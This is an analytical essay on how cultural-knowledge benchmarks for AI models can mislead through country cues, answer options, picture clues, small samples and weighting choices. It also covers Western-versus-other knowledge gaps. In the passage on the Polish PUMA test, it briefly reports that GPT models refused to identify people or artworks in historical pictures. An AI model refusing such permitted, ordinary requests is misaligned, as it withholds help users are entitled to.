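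Exams also favour the people whose language the state uses. Romanou and colleagues looked for exams in each country's official languages, so a minority that has no exams in its own language appears in INCLUDE only as the curriculum describes it. The accepted answer in an exam is also the official one. Exams in two neighbouring countries may treat the same war differently, and Romanou and colleagues want a benchmark to reflect such differences. But people within a country may also reject the version they learned at school, and an exam normally gives no credit for their view.

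Most adults have forgotten much of what they learned for school exams, so a model that passes those exams may know more than a country's residents about its kings and rivers but less about daily life there. Exam knowledge is still useful to someone who asks an assistant about traffic rules or medical licences, and an exam is probably the best available test of it.

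## What the question gives away: country names, answer options and pictures

A model can sometimes answer an item without the knowledge the item is meant to test, because the wording, the options or the picture points to the answer. An item can also leave out information that even a well-informed person would need to answer it. Including the country's name can cause the first problem, and omitting it can cause the second.

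### Naming the country

Branco and colleagues wrote their Portuguese benchmark partly to avoid such cues. They asked question writers to phrase questions as they would in casual conversation, without mentioning Portugal or using proper names. A question about the "Venice of Portugal" breaks this rule. They also criticise BertaQA, a test on Basque culture, because its questions name local people and places, which steers a model towards the right culture.

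To measure the effect, they compared their 327 questions with 232 made by BLEnD's method. For the second set, they machine-translated some of BLEnD's questions, corrected them by hand and supplied Portuguese answers. They gave both sets to seven models, first as written and then with an instruction to assume a Portuguese cultural context. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Own questions, as written | Own questions, with instruction | BLEnD-style, as written | BLEnD-style, with instruction |
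|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 77.7 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 | 51.7 | 53.4 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6 | 57.2 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.3 | 38.5 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| Llama 8B | 9.8 | 40.4 | 40.5 | 44.0 |
| Sabiá 7B | 8.0 | 27.8 | 19.8 | 31.0 |

The instruction raised Gemini's score on the first set from 117 correct answers to 254, but changed its score on the second set by only one question. One would expect this if the BLEnD-style questions already name Portugal, since the instruction then adds nothing. Sabiá, however, gained 11 points on the second set, so for a small model the instruction may do more than name the country.

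Branco and colleagues conclude that benchmarks like BLEnD hide a lack of alignment with a culture. They argue that people don't add "in Portugal" when they talk to a chatbot, so a test should check what a model assumes without that help. But the first set may simply be underspecified. For example, the question about the year of the republican revolution has the answer 1910 in Portugal but 1889 in Brazil, a Portuguese-speaking country with about twenty times the population. The guidelines even call for questions whose answers differ between Portuguese-speaking countries. A model that answers 1889 may know Portuguese history well and have guessed the more likely country.

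The writers did use European Portuguese, in which a bus is an "autocarro" and not an "ônibus", so some questions contain a subtle hint that a model could use. Gemini ran with its reasoning turned off, which probably made such hints harder to use. Counting how many of the wrong answers were right for Brazil would help show which explanation is better. The guidelines also called for questions that ChatGPT and similar models get wrong. Since the questions don't name a country, this probably favoured the ambiguous ones.

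The two Gervásio models are versions of Llama with extra training for Portuguese. On the questions as written, the larger one beat Llama by 14 points, and Branco and colleagues take this as a sign that their benchmark is better at telling specialised models from general ones. But with the instruction, Llama was two points ahead. The extra training seems to have taught the model to assume that questions are about Portugal, without adding much to what it knows about the country. That assumption is still useful to someone in Lisbon who asks about the first king.

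The experiment covers one culture, and nine students wrote the questions. An answer counted as correct if it contained the accepted answer word for word, so a model could lose credit for a different wording. These limitations are unlikely to explain a gain of 42 points, but they make its exact size uncertain.

Naming the country matters much less when an item has other clues. Romero and colleagues ran CVQA with and without the country in the prompt. LLaVA-1.5, one of the better open models they tested, scored 49.6% with it and 48.3% without, and some models did slightly better without it. CVQA's pictures and answer options probably already narrow down the country. GIMMICK's picture questions have no options, which may be why a country cue helped much more there. In *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (Irawan, Hanif and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 scored 74.7% on CVQA without the country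 named, about the same as GPT-4o's 75.4% in 2024 with it named.

Users often reveal where they live without saying so. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tests models on conversations that contain cues such as the name of a shopping site (Fnac for France, Flipkart for India or Coupang for South Korea). The researchers then ask about matters of judgement, such as whether 6 p.m. is afternoon or evening. As the cues accumulate, the models' answers differ more between countries. The questions have no correct answers, so this shows only that the models react to the cues. Still, a test with indirect cues resembles real use more closely than one that names the country or gives no hint.

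### When the country's name is not enough

A question can name a country and still be impossible to answer. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in NormAd. Each of NormAd's 2,615 stories asks whether someone's behaviour is acceptable, and the accepted answer is yes, no or neither. A model sees the story with a specific rule of etiquette, with a country and an abstract value, or with the country alone.

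For 797 of the stories in NormAd, the accepted answer is "neither". NormAd pairs each of these stories with a rule from a different cultural group of countries, so "neither" means that the rule is irrelevant to the scene. The prompt doesn't explain this. When the prompt gives only a country, it leaves out the rule and names a country other than the one the story was written for, so nobody could work out that the answer is "neither".

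Singh and colleagues tested seven models, and the share of these stories that they correctly answered "neither" fell from 47% with the rule to 14% with the value and 5% with the country alone. Overall accuracy fell from 78% to 55%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the models know little about each country's manners. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, dropped from 92.8% to 65.3%. Given only the country, it recognised none of the "neither" stories, so it must have answered about 94% of the other 1,818 correctly. A model that got all of those right and never chose "neither" would score 69.5%.

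The three-way question asks models to decide both whether the rule applies to the scene and whether the behaviour follows it. Singh and colleagues tested these decisions separately and scored the answers with Youden's J, which adds the shares of correct answers in the two classes and subtracts one, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect judgement scores 1. When given the rule, the models averaged 0.63 on whether it applied and 0.88 on whether the behaviour was acceptable. When given only the country, they averaged 0.05 and 0.53. The models therefore seem to know something about manners in the countries named, though some of the 0.53 may come from behaviour that would be rude almost anywhere.

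Explaining "neither" in the prompt raised correct use of that answer by 33 points when models could see the rule, but by only 12 points when they saw only the country. In both cases, models also made more mistakes on the yes and no stories. Another version of the prompt asked about relevance in every answer option. With this version, models that saw only the country correctly identified 69% of the "neither" stories, but also wrongly answered "neither" for 59% of the others.

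Singh and colleagues recommend reporting two decisions separately: whether a rule applies, and whether the behaviour follows it. This works cleanly only for strong models. The two commercial models kept the decisions apart when given the rule, but the five small open ones tended to say that a rule didn't apply when the behaviour broke it. For existing NormAd results where models were given only a country, the simplest fix is probably to count only the stories whose correct answer is yes or no.

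### Answer options as clues

In a multiple-choice test, the options can give the answer away even to a program that never sees the question. Chiu and colleagues tested this on the first version of CulturalBench. They used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to pick the option closest in meaning to the name of the culture. This method was right 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

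One CulturalBench question asks what Singaporeans add to the end of a sentence to show exasperation, and the options are "yah", "yo", "eh" and "leh". Someone who has never been to Singapore might pick "leh" just because it sounds the least like English. The AI helper that drafted the benchmark's options may have made such guesses easier by writing wrong answers that have no particular connection with the country.

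Chiu and colleagues offer the hard, true-or-false version of the benchmark as a way to block such shortcuts. GPT-4o scored 61.5% on it, 27.3 points below its 88.8% on the easy version. Shortcuts can explain only a small part of this drop. Suppose that on the easy version GPT-4o knew some of the answers and otherwise chose the most typical-sounding option, which was right 40% of the time. To score 88.8%, it would have needed to know about 81% of the answers, so it would be expected to score over 80% on the hard version too.

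The scoring rule probably explains more. A model that judges each option correctly 88.6% of the time gets all four right about 62% of the time (0.886⁴) if its mistakes are independent. GPT-4o's two scores are therefore compatible with the same level of knowledge. The voting rule makes the hard version harder still, because an option counts as false even if three of the five annotators ticked it. This matters less in the easy version, where the model only has to pick the option with at least four votes.

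Neither version is clearly the right measure, because the easy one rewards plausible guesses and the hard one gives no credit to a model that is right about three options out of four. A useful middle course would be to report the share of individual true-or-false judgements that a model gets right, especially alongside how many true options it accepted and how many false ones it rejected.

Romero and colleagues instead removed the options from CVQA's prompts, and LLaVA-1.5 fell from 49.6% to 30%. They take this as a sign that models are even less reliable in practice, where users don't supply four possible answers. But they calculated how likely the model was to produce each of the four options and took the likeliest, rather than letting it write its own answer. Random choice would therefore still score 25%, only slightly less than LLaVA did. The method may also favour common phrases, such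 as the name of a capital over that of a smaller city.

The wrong options can also give away the answer. BLEnD takes them from other countries' answers, so a model can pick the right snack for South Korean preschoolers by recognising which of four snacks is Korean, without knowing what preschoolers eat. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reversed 313 of BLEnD's templates with answers that can be photographed, asking which of four places a thing belongs to.

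The average score of the 12 models tested fell only slightly, from 54.0% on the original form to 52.0% on the reversed one. But accuracy on the United States rose from 64.9% to 77.4%, while accuracy on North Korea fell from 49.5% to 35.5%. The gap between them grew from 15 points to 42, although both forms tested the same facts. Tan and colleagues suggest that models default to well-documented countries when they are unsure where something comes from. Such a model gets some American questions right without knowing the answer and gets some similar questions about North Korea wrong, so when the options are countries, a country's score partly measures how readily the model guesses it.

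*Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) presents a Polish test for vision-language models and includes a check that other benchmark builders could copy. The researchers run the models once with only the picture and any answer options, to see how much the options reveal, and once without the picture, to see how much the text reveals.

### What a picture shows besides its subject

Models can answer some picture questions without the picture. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) reports that this is true of over 15% of the items in existing benchmarks, though it covers picture tests in general, not cultural ones. Sometimes common sense is enough, and sometimes the wording gives a hint. For example, a question about what is unusual in the colour of a rose implies that the rose isn't red.

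*Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* reports a test of whether the questions in CulturalVQA can be answered without their pictures. GPT-4 was given the question alone, then the question with the country, and then the question with the names of things that Google Lens, an image search tool, had recognised in the picture. The country and the labels both helped, but GPT-4 still did far worse than when it had the picture. The questions therefore need the pictures, except perhaps many of those on Brazil, where the labels worked very well.

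For nationality, a few words can sometimes replace a picture. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies the values that models attribute to people, and it swaps each picture for a sentence describing its setting, such as a Christian church. For religion, the correlation that measures how well Qwen2.5-VL's answers fit fell from 0.41 to 0.04, but for nationality some results improved. The study tests values rather than knowledge, but a benchmark builder who removes a picture and leaves the country's name in the question should expect similar results.

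Testing a model without the picture can't show which part of the picture it uses. A photograph of a dish may also contain a flag, a shop sign in Thai script or a famous building, and any of these can reveal the country to a model that doesn't recognise the dish. How common such clues are depends partly on where the pictures come from. GIMMICK takes its photographs from UNESCO nominations, so they probably show a tradition in full costume and a typical setting. Models may also have trained on the web pages that supplied CulturalVQA's pictures.

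Romero and colleagues encouraged CVQA's contributors to use their own photographs, so that models were less likely to have seen them. Contributors also blurred any text that would reveal the answer, and the researchers deleted hidden data such as the location. But a sign in the local script could stay if it didn't contain the answer. LLaVA-1.5 scored 49.7% on pictures from the web and 48.8% on contributors' own, and a few other models did slightly better on the personal ones. This is weak evidence about familiarity, because the two kinds of picture cover different subjects. People are more likely to have their own photographs of food, for example, than of film stars.

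Irawan and colleagues tested how strongly such clues affect models by adding false ones. They collected pictures of 243 dishes, garments and musical instruments from 57 countries and asked models for each item's name and country of origin. They then pasted another country's flag into the top right corner, a landmark into the bottom left, or both, each at most a fifth of the picture's width and height. The flag reduced accuracy by up to 18.4% and the landmark by up to 6.9%. When an image generator worked the clues into the scene, the average loss was about twice as large as with pasted clues.

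Gemini's written reasoning for some of its wrong answers shows how this happens. Given a picture of an embroidered garment with the flag of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it first placed the style in West or Central Africa and then chose the flag's country. It often considered the flag before anything else in the picture. A person might do the same, since a flag in the corner of a picture looks like a label. This objection applies less to the pasted landmarks, which had a much smaller effect.

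*World in a Frame* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) used a more natural kind of distraction. The researchers edited pictures of 247 dishes from 30 countries to show each dish on a plain white background, without people, tables or text. They then placed the dishes in front of streets and landmarks from five continents, as if someone were eating ramen near the Eiffel Tower. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, became 14 points less accurate on average at identifying the country of origin. Adding a second dish beside the first had a much smaller effect. When the researchers added a distraction, about 15% of the answers moved to the distraction's country, and another 12% to a different country on the same continent.

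Both experiments show that models rely on surroundings, but they don't measure how much this inflates scores on ordinary benchmarks, where the surroundings usually match the subject. Kim and colleagues' white-background pictures come closer to testing whether models recognize the dish itself. A further check would be to cover the dish and leave the background. If models could still name the country for most of the pictures, their scores on the full pictures would be little evidence that they know about food.

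Tan and colleagues' results suggest that using pictures can raise accuracy considerably. In a third form of their questions, the model sees a picture instead of the thing's name and again chooses the country. Average accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 52.0% when the question named the thing. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 63.4% to 92.0%. It got about 85% of the items it had missed in words right from the picture.

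Recognising a thing by sight can't easily explain this, since the written version names it. The pictures probably contained other clues to the country. An image generator produced all 4,916 pictures from prompts that included the question, the answer and the region, so it may well have added local clothes, furniture or scenery. Tan and colleagues warn that good scores on such picture questions can hide weak knowledge. They compared a sample of these images with real photographs that people had selected, and models scored almost the same on both. This suggests that the generated images are no more revealing than real ones, though real ones can also contain many clues.

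Using clues from the background can be sound reasoning, as when a traveller sees Korean signs on the wall and concludes that the soup is Korean. An assistant that ignored the signs would be less useful. Scores from pictures with natural backgrounds are suitable for predicting how often an assistant identifies a dish in its usual setting. They are a poor measure of whether it knows the dish itself, because an assistant that relies on the background could be misled by the view from the window of a Korean restaurant in Paris. Builders could report scores for plain and natural backgrounds side by side, as Kim and colleagues do, so that readers can use whichever suits their purpose.

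### Names and wording in free text

Tests that let a model write freely avoid answer options and pictures, but the text can contain misleading signs of cultural knowledge. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write stories and news reports about 18 occupations in English, French and Chinese. Other models then picked out culturally specific details, such as apple pie, coq au vin or the Moon Festival, and rated how relevant each was to the settings linked to the three languages. In both stories and news, details scored highest for the setting linked to the language of the text. This looks like evidence that models adapt their writing to the reader's culture.

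Feng and colleagues then trained a classifier to guess the original language from a single detail. It was right 99.1% of the time with the original wording, which is unsurprising because some of the words are in Chinese characters. Translating the details into English lowered accuracy to 72.1%, and also replacing names with a neutral marker lowered it to 55.8%. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, so the two changes together removed about two-thirds of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

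The remaining third shows that some of the cultural signal doesn't depend on names or language. The masking may have removed real cultural content, since the name of a festival is part of what a model knows about it. The study is also limited because only 6.6% of the stories and reports contained any such detail, and because Feng and colleagues tested details one at a time, so they could have missed differences in plot or in how characters treat one another.

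*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) reports a similar result for whole stories. Classifiers that guess a story's culture did much worse once the researchers masked the words associated with that culture. Much of what makes an AI-written story look local may therefore be its names, dishes and places. MAKIEval, which counts the dishes and book titles in a model's texts, measures only such details. A model could do well on it by writing the same dinner scene for every country and changing only the food.

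## From scores to claims about what a model knows

Suppose a model answers 68% of one country's questions correctly and 52% of another's. Most readers will conclude that it knows the first country better. Several things must be true for that conclusion to hold:

- Each country has enough questions that luck in choosing them can't explain the gap.
- Any average over subjects or countries uses weights that suit the claim.
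- The two sets of questions are equally hard for people who know each country equally well.
- The wording, language and marking help or hinder the model equally for both countries.
- The questions cover what people in each country know, beyond what catalogues, websites and exam boards have recorded.
- A model that answers correctly on the test can also use the knowledge when a user needs it.

### How many questions a country needs

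A benchmark's questions are a sample of the questions its builders could have written. If a model would get a share p of all such questions right, its score on n of them will fall within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p about 95% of the time. CulturalBench has 1,696 questions on 45 places, or about 38 per place. For a model that would get 60% of the questions on a place right, the margin is about 16 points either way. The margin for the difference between two places is √2 times as large, about 22 points, so the 16-point gap in the example could easily be due to chance.

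The table gives both margins for a model at 60%.

| Questions per country | Benchmark of about this size | Margin for one country | Margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | GIMMICK, picture questions | 25 points | 35 points |
| 38 | CulturalBench | 16 points | 22 points |
| 200 | CVQA | 7 points | 10 points |
| 370 | none | 5 points | 7 points |
| 500 | BLEnD, short answers | 4 points | 6 points |
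| 740 | none | 3.5 points | 5 points |

CulturalBench would need about 16,650 questions, ten times as many as it has, to get each of its 45 scores to within 5 points. This margin assumes that every question tests something different, so the true margin is often wider.

Readers tend to look at the top and bottom of a ranking, where luck has the largest effect. Suppose a model knew all 45 places equally well and had a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. With 38 questions per place, its best place would typically score in the high seventies and its worst in the low forties. About 50 of the 990 pairs of places would pass the usual statistical test for a real difference.

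The same benchmark can still compare models well, because the margin of error for a score on all 1,696 questions is only about 2 points. Combining countries into regions also narrows the margin. On the hard version of CulturalBench, the seven models that Chiu and colleagues compared averaged 20 points higher on North America than on the Middle East, and 6 points higher than on Northern Europe. If each region had 100 questions, the margin for a difference between two regions would be about 14 points, so chance could explain the 6-point gap but not the 20-point one. Averaging over seven models doesn't narrow these margins much, because the models answered the same questions and tend to fail the same ones.

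### Which average to report

A model's average over several regions depends on how much each region counts. In GIMMICK, the two largest open models averaged 24.04% on picture questions about the West and 9.32% on those about sub-Saharan Africa. Schneider and colleagues list 149 heritage elements and 23 countries for the West, and 73 elements and 40 countries for sub-Saharan Africa. The average for the two regions can therefore be any of these:

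- 19.2%, if every element counts equally: (149 × 24.04 + 73 × 9.32) / 222
- 16.7%, if both regions count equally
- 14.7%, if every country counts equally: (23 × 24.04 + 40 × 9.32) / 63

Weighting by elements is right for measuring how well a model covers UNESCO's lists. Weighting by countries is better for a claim about a typical country, and a developer with users worldwide would probably want to weight by population.

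The choice of weights can also change which model ranks first. Suppose model X scores 30% on the West and 6% on sub-Saharan Africa, and model Y scores 22% and 12%. X leads by 22.1% to 18.7% when every element counts equally, but Y leads by 15.7% to 14.8% when every country counts equally. Publishing the score for each region, as Schneider and colleagues do, lets readers apply their own weights. The same applies to averages over facets.

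### Whether the questions are equally hard

People from different countries write questions of different difficulty, and the difference can't be measured from the scores. Using the same template questions everywhere keeps the wording the same, but a template may suit one country better than another. BLEnD's annotators in Northern Nigeria replied "don't know" nearly five times as often as those in South Korea.

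The usual remedy is a human baseline, the score that people from a country get on the questions about it. In CulturalVQA, GPT-4o scored 11 points higher on Iran than on Rwanda, but it was further behind Iranians than behind Rwandans. This would show that the model knows Rwanda better only if the Iranians who took the test know Iran about as well as the Rwandans who took it know Rwanda. If the Rwandan group was younger or had lived abroad for longer, its low score would make the model look better on Rwanda than it is.

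Iranians and Rwandans answered different questions, so their scores have no common scale. A third group, say people from Peru, could provide one by answering both sets. If the Peruvians got 45% right on one country and 25% on the other, the first set would contain more questions that anyone can guess. Each country needs its own baseline anyway, because the 92.4% that Chiu and colleagues report for people is a single figure for all 45 places and can't correct the score for any one of them.

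A low human score may also mean that people disagree, rather than that the questions are hard. Cultural Consensus Theory, which the anthropologist A. Kimball Romney and colleagues published in 1986, can help separate the two. It estimates how much each respondent knows (their competence) without an answer key, assuming that people who know the shared answers will agree. In its simplest form, two people with competences D₁ and D₂ choose the same one of L options with probability D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L. For example, competences of 0.8 and 0.5 with four options give 0.4 + 0.6/4, or 55%.

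Researchers estimate each person's competence from the agreement between all pairs of respondents. They then estimate the shared answers, giving more weight to more competent people. If a single set of shared answers can't explain most of the agreement, the group probably contains more than one culture, as with the Yoruba and Igbo names for the drum in CulturalVQA.

*Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) applies this theory to language models. Here, competence means agreement with the group, so someone who keeps a minority custom gets a low score however well they know it. A model can get a high score by always giving the majority's answer.

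### How specific a question is to a culture

Questions also differ in how specific they are to one culture. Taking milk out of the refrigerator is normal almost everywhere, while lifting a small bowl to one's mouth is normal in Japan and may be taboo in neighbouring countries. If a benchmark includes more questions about widely shared practices for one country than for another, models will seem to know the first country better.

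Ohashi and Iyatomi (2026), in *Conceptual Cultural Index*, propose a measure of this. A language model estimates how common a sentence is in each of several countries, from 0 to 1, and the researchers average three runs. The index is the estimate for the target country minus the average of the estimates for the others:

CCI = p(target) − average of p(other countries)

Suppose a custom gets 0.9 for Japan, 0.5 for China, 0.2 for South Korea and 0.05 for the United States. The other three average 0.25, so the index is 0.65. If Brazil and France, at 0.05 each, replaced China and South Korea, the index would be 0.85. The index therefore means little unless the builder says which countries are in the comparison.

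Ohashi and Iyatomi tested the index on 200 sentences about Japanese culture and 200 general ones, using five models to make the estimates. With the best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a randomly chosen Japanese sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen general one 95.6% of the time. Asking that model directly for a specificity score worked just as well (96.3%), but the index was clearly better for three of the four weaker models. The test is somewhat circular, because GPT-5 wrote the sentences and the researchers only removed duplicates and clear mistakes. It shows that models largely agree about what is typically Japanese, but people in Japan might judge the sentences differently.

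The index is most useful for splitting an existing benchmark. Ohashi and Iyatomi calculated it for two Japanese tests, JCommonsenseQA (common sense) and JCommonsenseMorality (moral judgement). The table combines their results into two bands. The first two models are multilingual, and llm-jp specialises in Japanese.

| Test | Model | Accuracy, index 0.1 or less | Accuracy, index above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
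| Common sense | Qwen 2.5 | 94.0% | 86.8% |
| Common sense | Llama 3.1 | 89.9% | 81.4% |
| Common sense | llm-jp 3.1 | 96.7% | 94.3% |
| Moral judgement | Qwen 2.5 | 84.6% | 74.1% |
| Moral judgement | Llama 3.1 | 83.6% | 69.5% |
| Moral judgement | llm-jp 3.1 | 92.4% | 89.0% |

The multilingual models score 7 to 14 points lower on the more Japanese questions, while llm-jp, the specialised model, scores only 2 to 3 points lower. llm-jp acts a little like a human baseline. Because it does almost equally well on both sets of questions, the multilingual models' losses probably reflect missing knowledge of Japan more than harder questions. The evidence is weaker for common sense than for moral judgement, because llm-jp also made about 70% more errors on the more Japanese common-sense questions, though it made few on the others. More than half of the common-sense questions and four-fifths of the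 moral ones have an index of 0.1 or less, so a high total score on either test is weak evidence that a model knows much about Japan.

Comparisons between countries would be fairer if benchmark builders used questions with similar index values for each country. But the index depends on a model's estimates, which are likely to be worst for the countries that models know least about. Ohashi and Iyatomi acknowledge that the index inherits the models' biases, and they have tested it only for Japan. The index also measures who follows a custom, not who knows about it. Sushi, for example, is typically Japanese, but every model can answer questions about it.

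### Whether models know the West best

Researchers often report that models know Western countries better than others. The table lists some of these gaps, largest first. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

| Test | Source of the questions | Western or richer group | Comparison group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD, local languages, 16 models | Answers from local people to shared templates | United States 79% | Ethiopia 12% | 67 |
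| CulturalVQA, GPT-4o | Local people, from web pictures | United States 67% | Rwanda 46% | 21 |
| CulturalBench, hard version, seven models | Local people | North America 57.9% | Middle East 37.8% | 20 |
| GIMMICK, picture questions, two largest open models | UNESCO's lists | West 24.0% | Sub-Saharan Africa 9.3% | 15 |
| GIMMICK, describing a tradition, GPT-4o | UNESCO's lists | West 53.7 out of 100 | Sub-Saharan Africa 43.7 | 10 |
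| CultureAtlas, ChatGPT | Wikipedia | Richer countries 93.6% | Poorer countries 92.1% | 1.5 |
| CulturalVQA, GPT-4o | Local people, from web pictures | United States 67% | Brazil 76% | −9 |

The size of a gap in points depends partly on how hard the test is. GIMMICK's gap is smaller than CulturalBench's in points (15 against 20) but larger in odds. The odds of a right answer were about 3.1 times as high for the West in GIMMICK, and 2.3 times as high for North America in CulturalBench. ChatGPT got nearly everything right in CultureAtlas, so a large gap was hardly possible there.

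These tests were built in very different ways and mostly agree, which is good evidence that the gap between the United States and much of Africa and the Middle East is real. It is much weaker evidence that the West as a whole has an advantage. In CulturalBench, the seven models averaged 51.5% on South Asia, level with Northern Europe, while Eastern Europe tied with South America at 41.5%. GPT-4o scored 64.6% on East Asia and 56.2% on Western Europe. In a test of taboos by He and colleagues, models were most accurate about the English-speaking countries, Protestant and Catholic Europe and the Confucian countries of East Asia, and least accurate about regions such as Orthodox Europe and West and South Asia. The amount of text about each place fits these results better than a division between the West and the rest does, though South Asia did well in CulturalBench and badly in the taboo test.

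The gap also depends on the task. In GIMMICK it nearly vanished when models only had to say where a tradition came from, so the claim that a model "knows Ethiopia less well" may hold for naming traditions but not for identifying where they came from.

In CulturALL, Lin and colleagues found that Serbian questions were relatively easy and Japanese ones hard, and that the order of the languages changed from model to model. This seems to contradict the usual pattern, but who wrote the questions may explain some of it. A Serbian wrote the Serbian questions, while the Japanese annotator was Chinese and had studied the language for ten years and spent one year in Japan, although Lin and colleagues say that their non-native annotators had lived in the language community for more than five years. Chinese annotators also covered Korean, Spanish and English. Someone who learned about a country mainly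 by studying it may ask about rules that few residents think about.

The newest results come mostly from tests of a single country. *PUMA* (Dadas, Perełkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 tasks about Poland and the Polish language. These include 300 questions about pictures, with 100 each on history and culture, contemporary life, and geography. GPT-4o got 43% of the 300 right, GPT-5.5 75%, Claude Fable 5 74% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 83%. Eastern Europe was one of the weaker regions in CulturalBench, so this is a large improvement, and newer models have come out since.

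The Polish results cover only one country, so they can't show whether the gap between countries has narrowed. One might expect that it has, because Schneider and colleagues found that larger models' scores fell proportionally less between the West and the weakest region. Testing current models on BLEnD or CulturalBench would answer the question better than another test of one country.

PUMA also shows that a wrong answer doesn't always mean the model lacks the knowledge. GPT models more often refused to identify people or works of art in pictures, even historical ones, and Dadas and colleagues think this partly explains their lower scores. Claude Fable 5 scored 85% on geography and 62% on contemporary life, which includes film, television and show business. If a model refuses to name faces, it will appear to know less about a country whose questions show many portraits than about one whose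 questions show landscapes. Reporting refusals separately from wrong answers would make this easy to see.

### Patterns across 170 countries

All these tests check separate facts. Someone can know few facts about a country and still understand that its wedding customs probably differ from their own, and ask about them. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025) argues that researchers should measure this more general ability as well. One part of it is variational awareness, roughly knowing which things vary between cultures. Another is the ability to explain and negotiate differences, which the paper considers a job for the whole AI system and not the model alone. These skills remain useful even if the system knows a user's background, because cultures change.

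*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tries to measure variational awareness. According to *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an account of the study by MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, the researchers covered nine domains, including food, religion, language, holidays and currency. In each domain, they asked a model the same question about each of 170 countries and recorded the probability it gave to every answer on a complete list. They then calculated how similar the answers were for each pair of countries.

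Two numbers summarise the resulting network of countries. Effective rank counts the distinct patterns in it. If all 170 countries had the same answer there would be one pattern, and if no two had anything in common there would be 170. The spectral gap ratio is high when countries share answers and low when they don't. Together, the two numbers put each domain into one of four types:

| Distinct patterns | Sharing between countries | Example | Why |
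|---|---|---|---|
| Few | High | House numbers | Much the same everywhere |
| Many | Low | Currency | Nearly every country has its own |
| Many | High | Food | Shared staples with local variations |
| Few | Low | Religion | A few large blocs of countries |

All eight models the researchers tested put food in the same type as currency, as if no two cuisines had anything in common. The researchers conclude that models have learned national dishes as separate labels and miss the ingredients and cooking styles that neighbouring countries share.

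The human data support this less clearly than one might expect. Eighty people, five from each of 16 world regions, ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. According to MBZUAI, they too put national dishes near currency at the country-specific end, and convenience foods at the other end. This ranking can't show whether people also group cuisines into families, so the case against the models rests mainly on the researchers' own view of food. That view is reasonable, but asking for a national dish also invites an answer that no other country would give.

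Some evidence suggests that models represent countries as belonging to regions. Arif and colleagues compared the internal states of three models as they processed etiquette norms from 75 countries. The distance between two countries in the same world region averaged 72% to 81% of the distance between countries in different regions. The three models also broadly agreed about which countries were alike. Arif and colleagues caution that this shows how a model groups countries, not whether the grouping is right. The distances also come from a single point in each model's processing.

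Larger models didn't do consistently better in the ICML study. Llama's 8-billion-parameter version matched the human ranking best, ahead of the 70-billion one, and the 2- and 9-billion versions of Google's Gemma did about equally well. The researchers see a plateau at around two billion parameters. With only nine domains to rank, though, swapping a couple of them can change the order of the models. The study also left out the large commercial models, so it can't show whether they fit the plateau.

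The researchers then tested whether the measure predicts anything useful. GPT-4o played users based on the real breakfast habits of ten volunteers, and six models recommended recipes in 1,200 conversations. Llama models, which had matched the human pattern well, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes. Gemma models did worse, despite scoring well on factual tests. This is promising, but a comparison of six models from a few families can't separate the effect of cultural structure from other differences between Llama and Gemma, such as how readily each asks questions. Seven of the volunteers rated some of the conversations without knowing which model produced them. They ranked the models much as the automatic judge had, but found the recipes repetitive and clichéd.

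### Knowing a custom and acting on it

Users' requests often lack the cultural cues that test questions contain. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to prompts with and without a named culture. Most of the models did more than 10% worse without the explicit context. Adjusting a model's internal state also brought out the local answers, and the same adjustment worked across languages and tasks. This suggests that the models had the knowledge but weren't using it.

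CulturALL's questions require the model to infer the country, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 44.48% to 36.40% when Lin and colleagues translated the questions into English. They think translation weakens the cultural context. It may also remove a clue to the country, since a question written in Serbian points to Serbia.

He and colleagues study the difference most directly, with taboos. For example, giving a man a green hat in China implies that his wife is unfaithful, but in Saudi Arabia green has good associations. Their benchmark, CulShield, has three kinds of question:

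- **Knowledge questions** ask whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat.
- **Over-sensitivity questions** change the country, for example to Saudi Arabia, so that the answer is reversed.
- **Trap questions** hide the taboo in an innocent request. In this style, a user might ask for a message to go with a green hat for a Chinese colleague.

A model that always answers "no" would get every knowledge question like the one about China right and every question like the one about Saudi Arabia wrong. Subtracting the percentage of false alarms on the second kind from the percentage of correct answers on the first gives a fairer measure, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect judgement. The table shows this difference for five models questioned in English, along with how often they fell into the traps.

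| Model | Knowledge questions right | False alarms | Difference | Traps that caught the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, with reasoning | 76.3% | 13.2% | 63.1 | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.9% | 10.8% | 60.1 | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.1% | 19.7% | 56.4 | 71.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2% | 29.3% | 34.9 | 82.3% |
| PolyLM 13B | 45.3% | 41.7% | 3.6 | 92.2% |

PolyLM could hardly tell a taboo from a harmless act. Gemini scored almost as high on knowledge as the best model here but still fell into 87% of the traps. Ranking these models by knowledge would therefore be a poor guide to which is safest to ask for advice about a gift. All five are small or have newer successors, so the figures may not describe current models.

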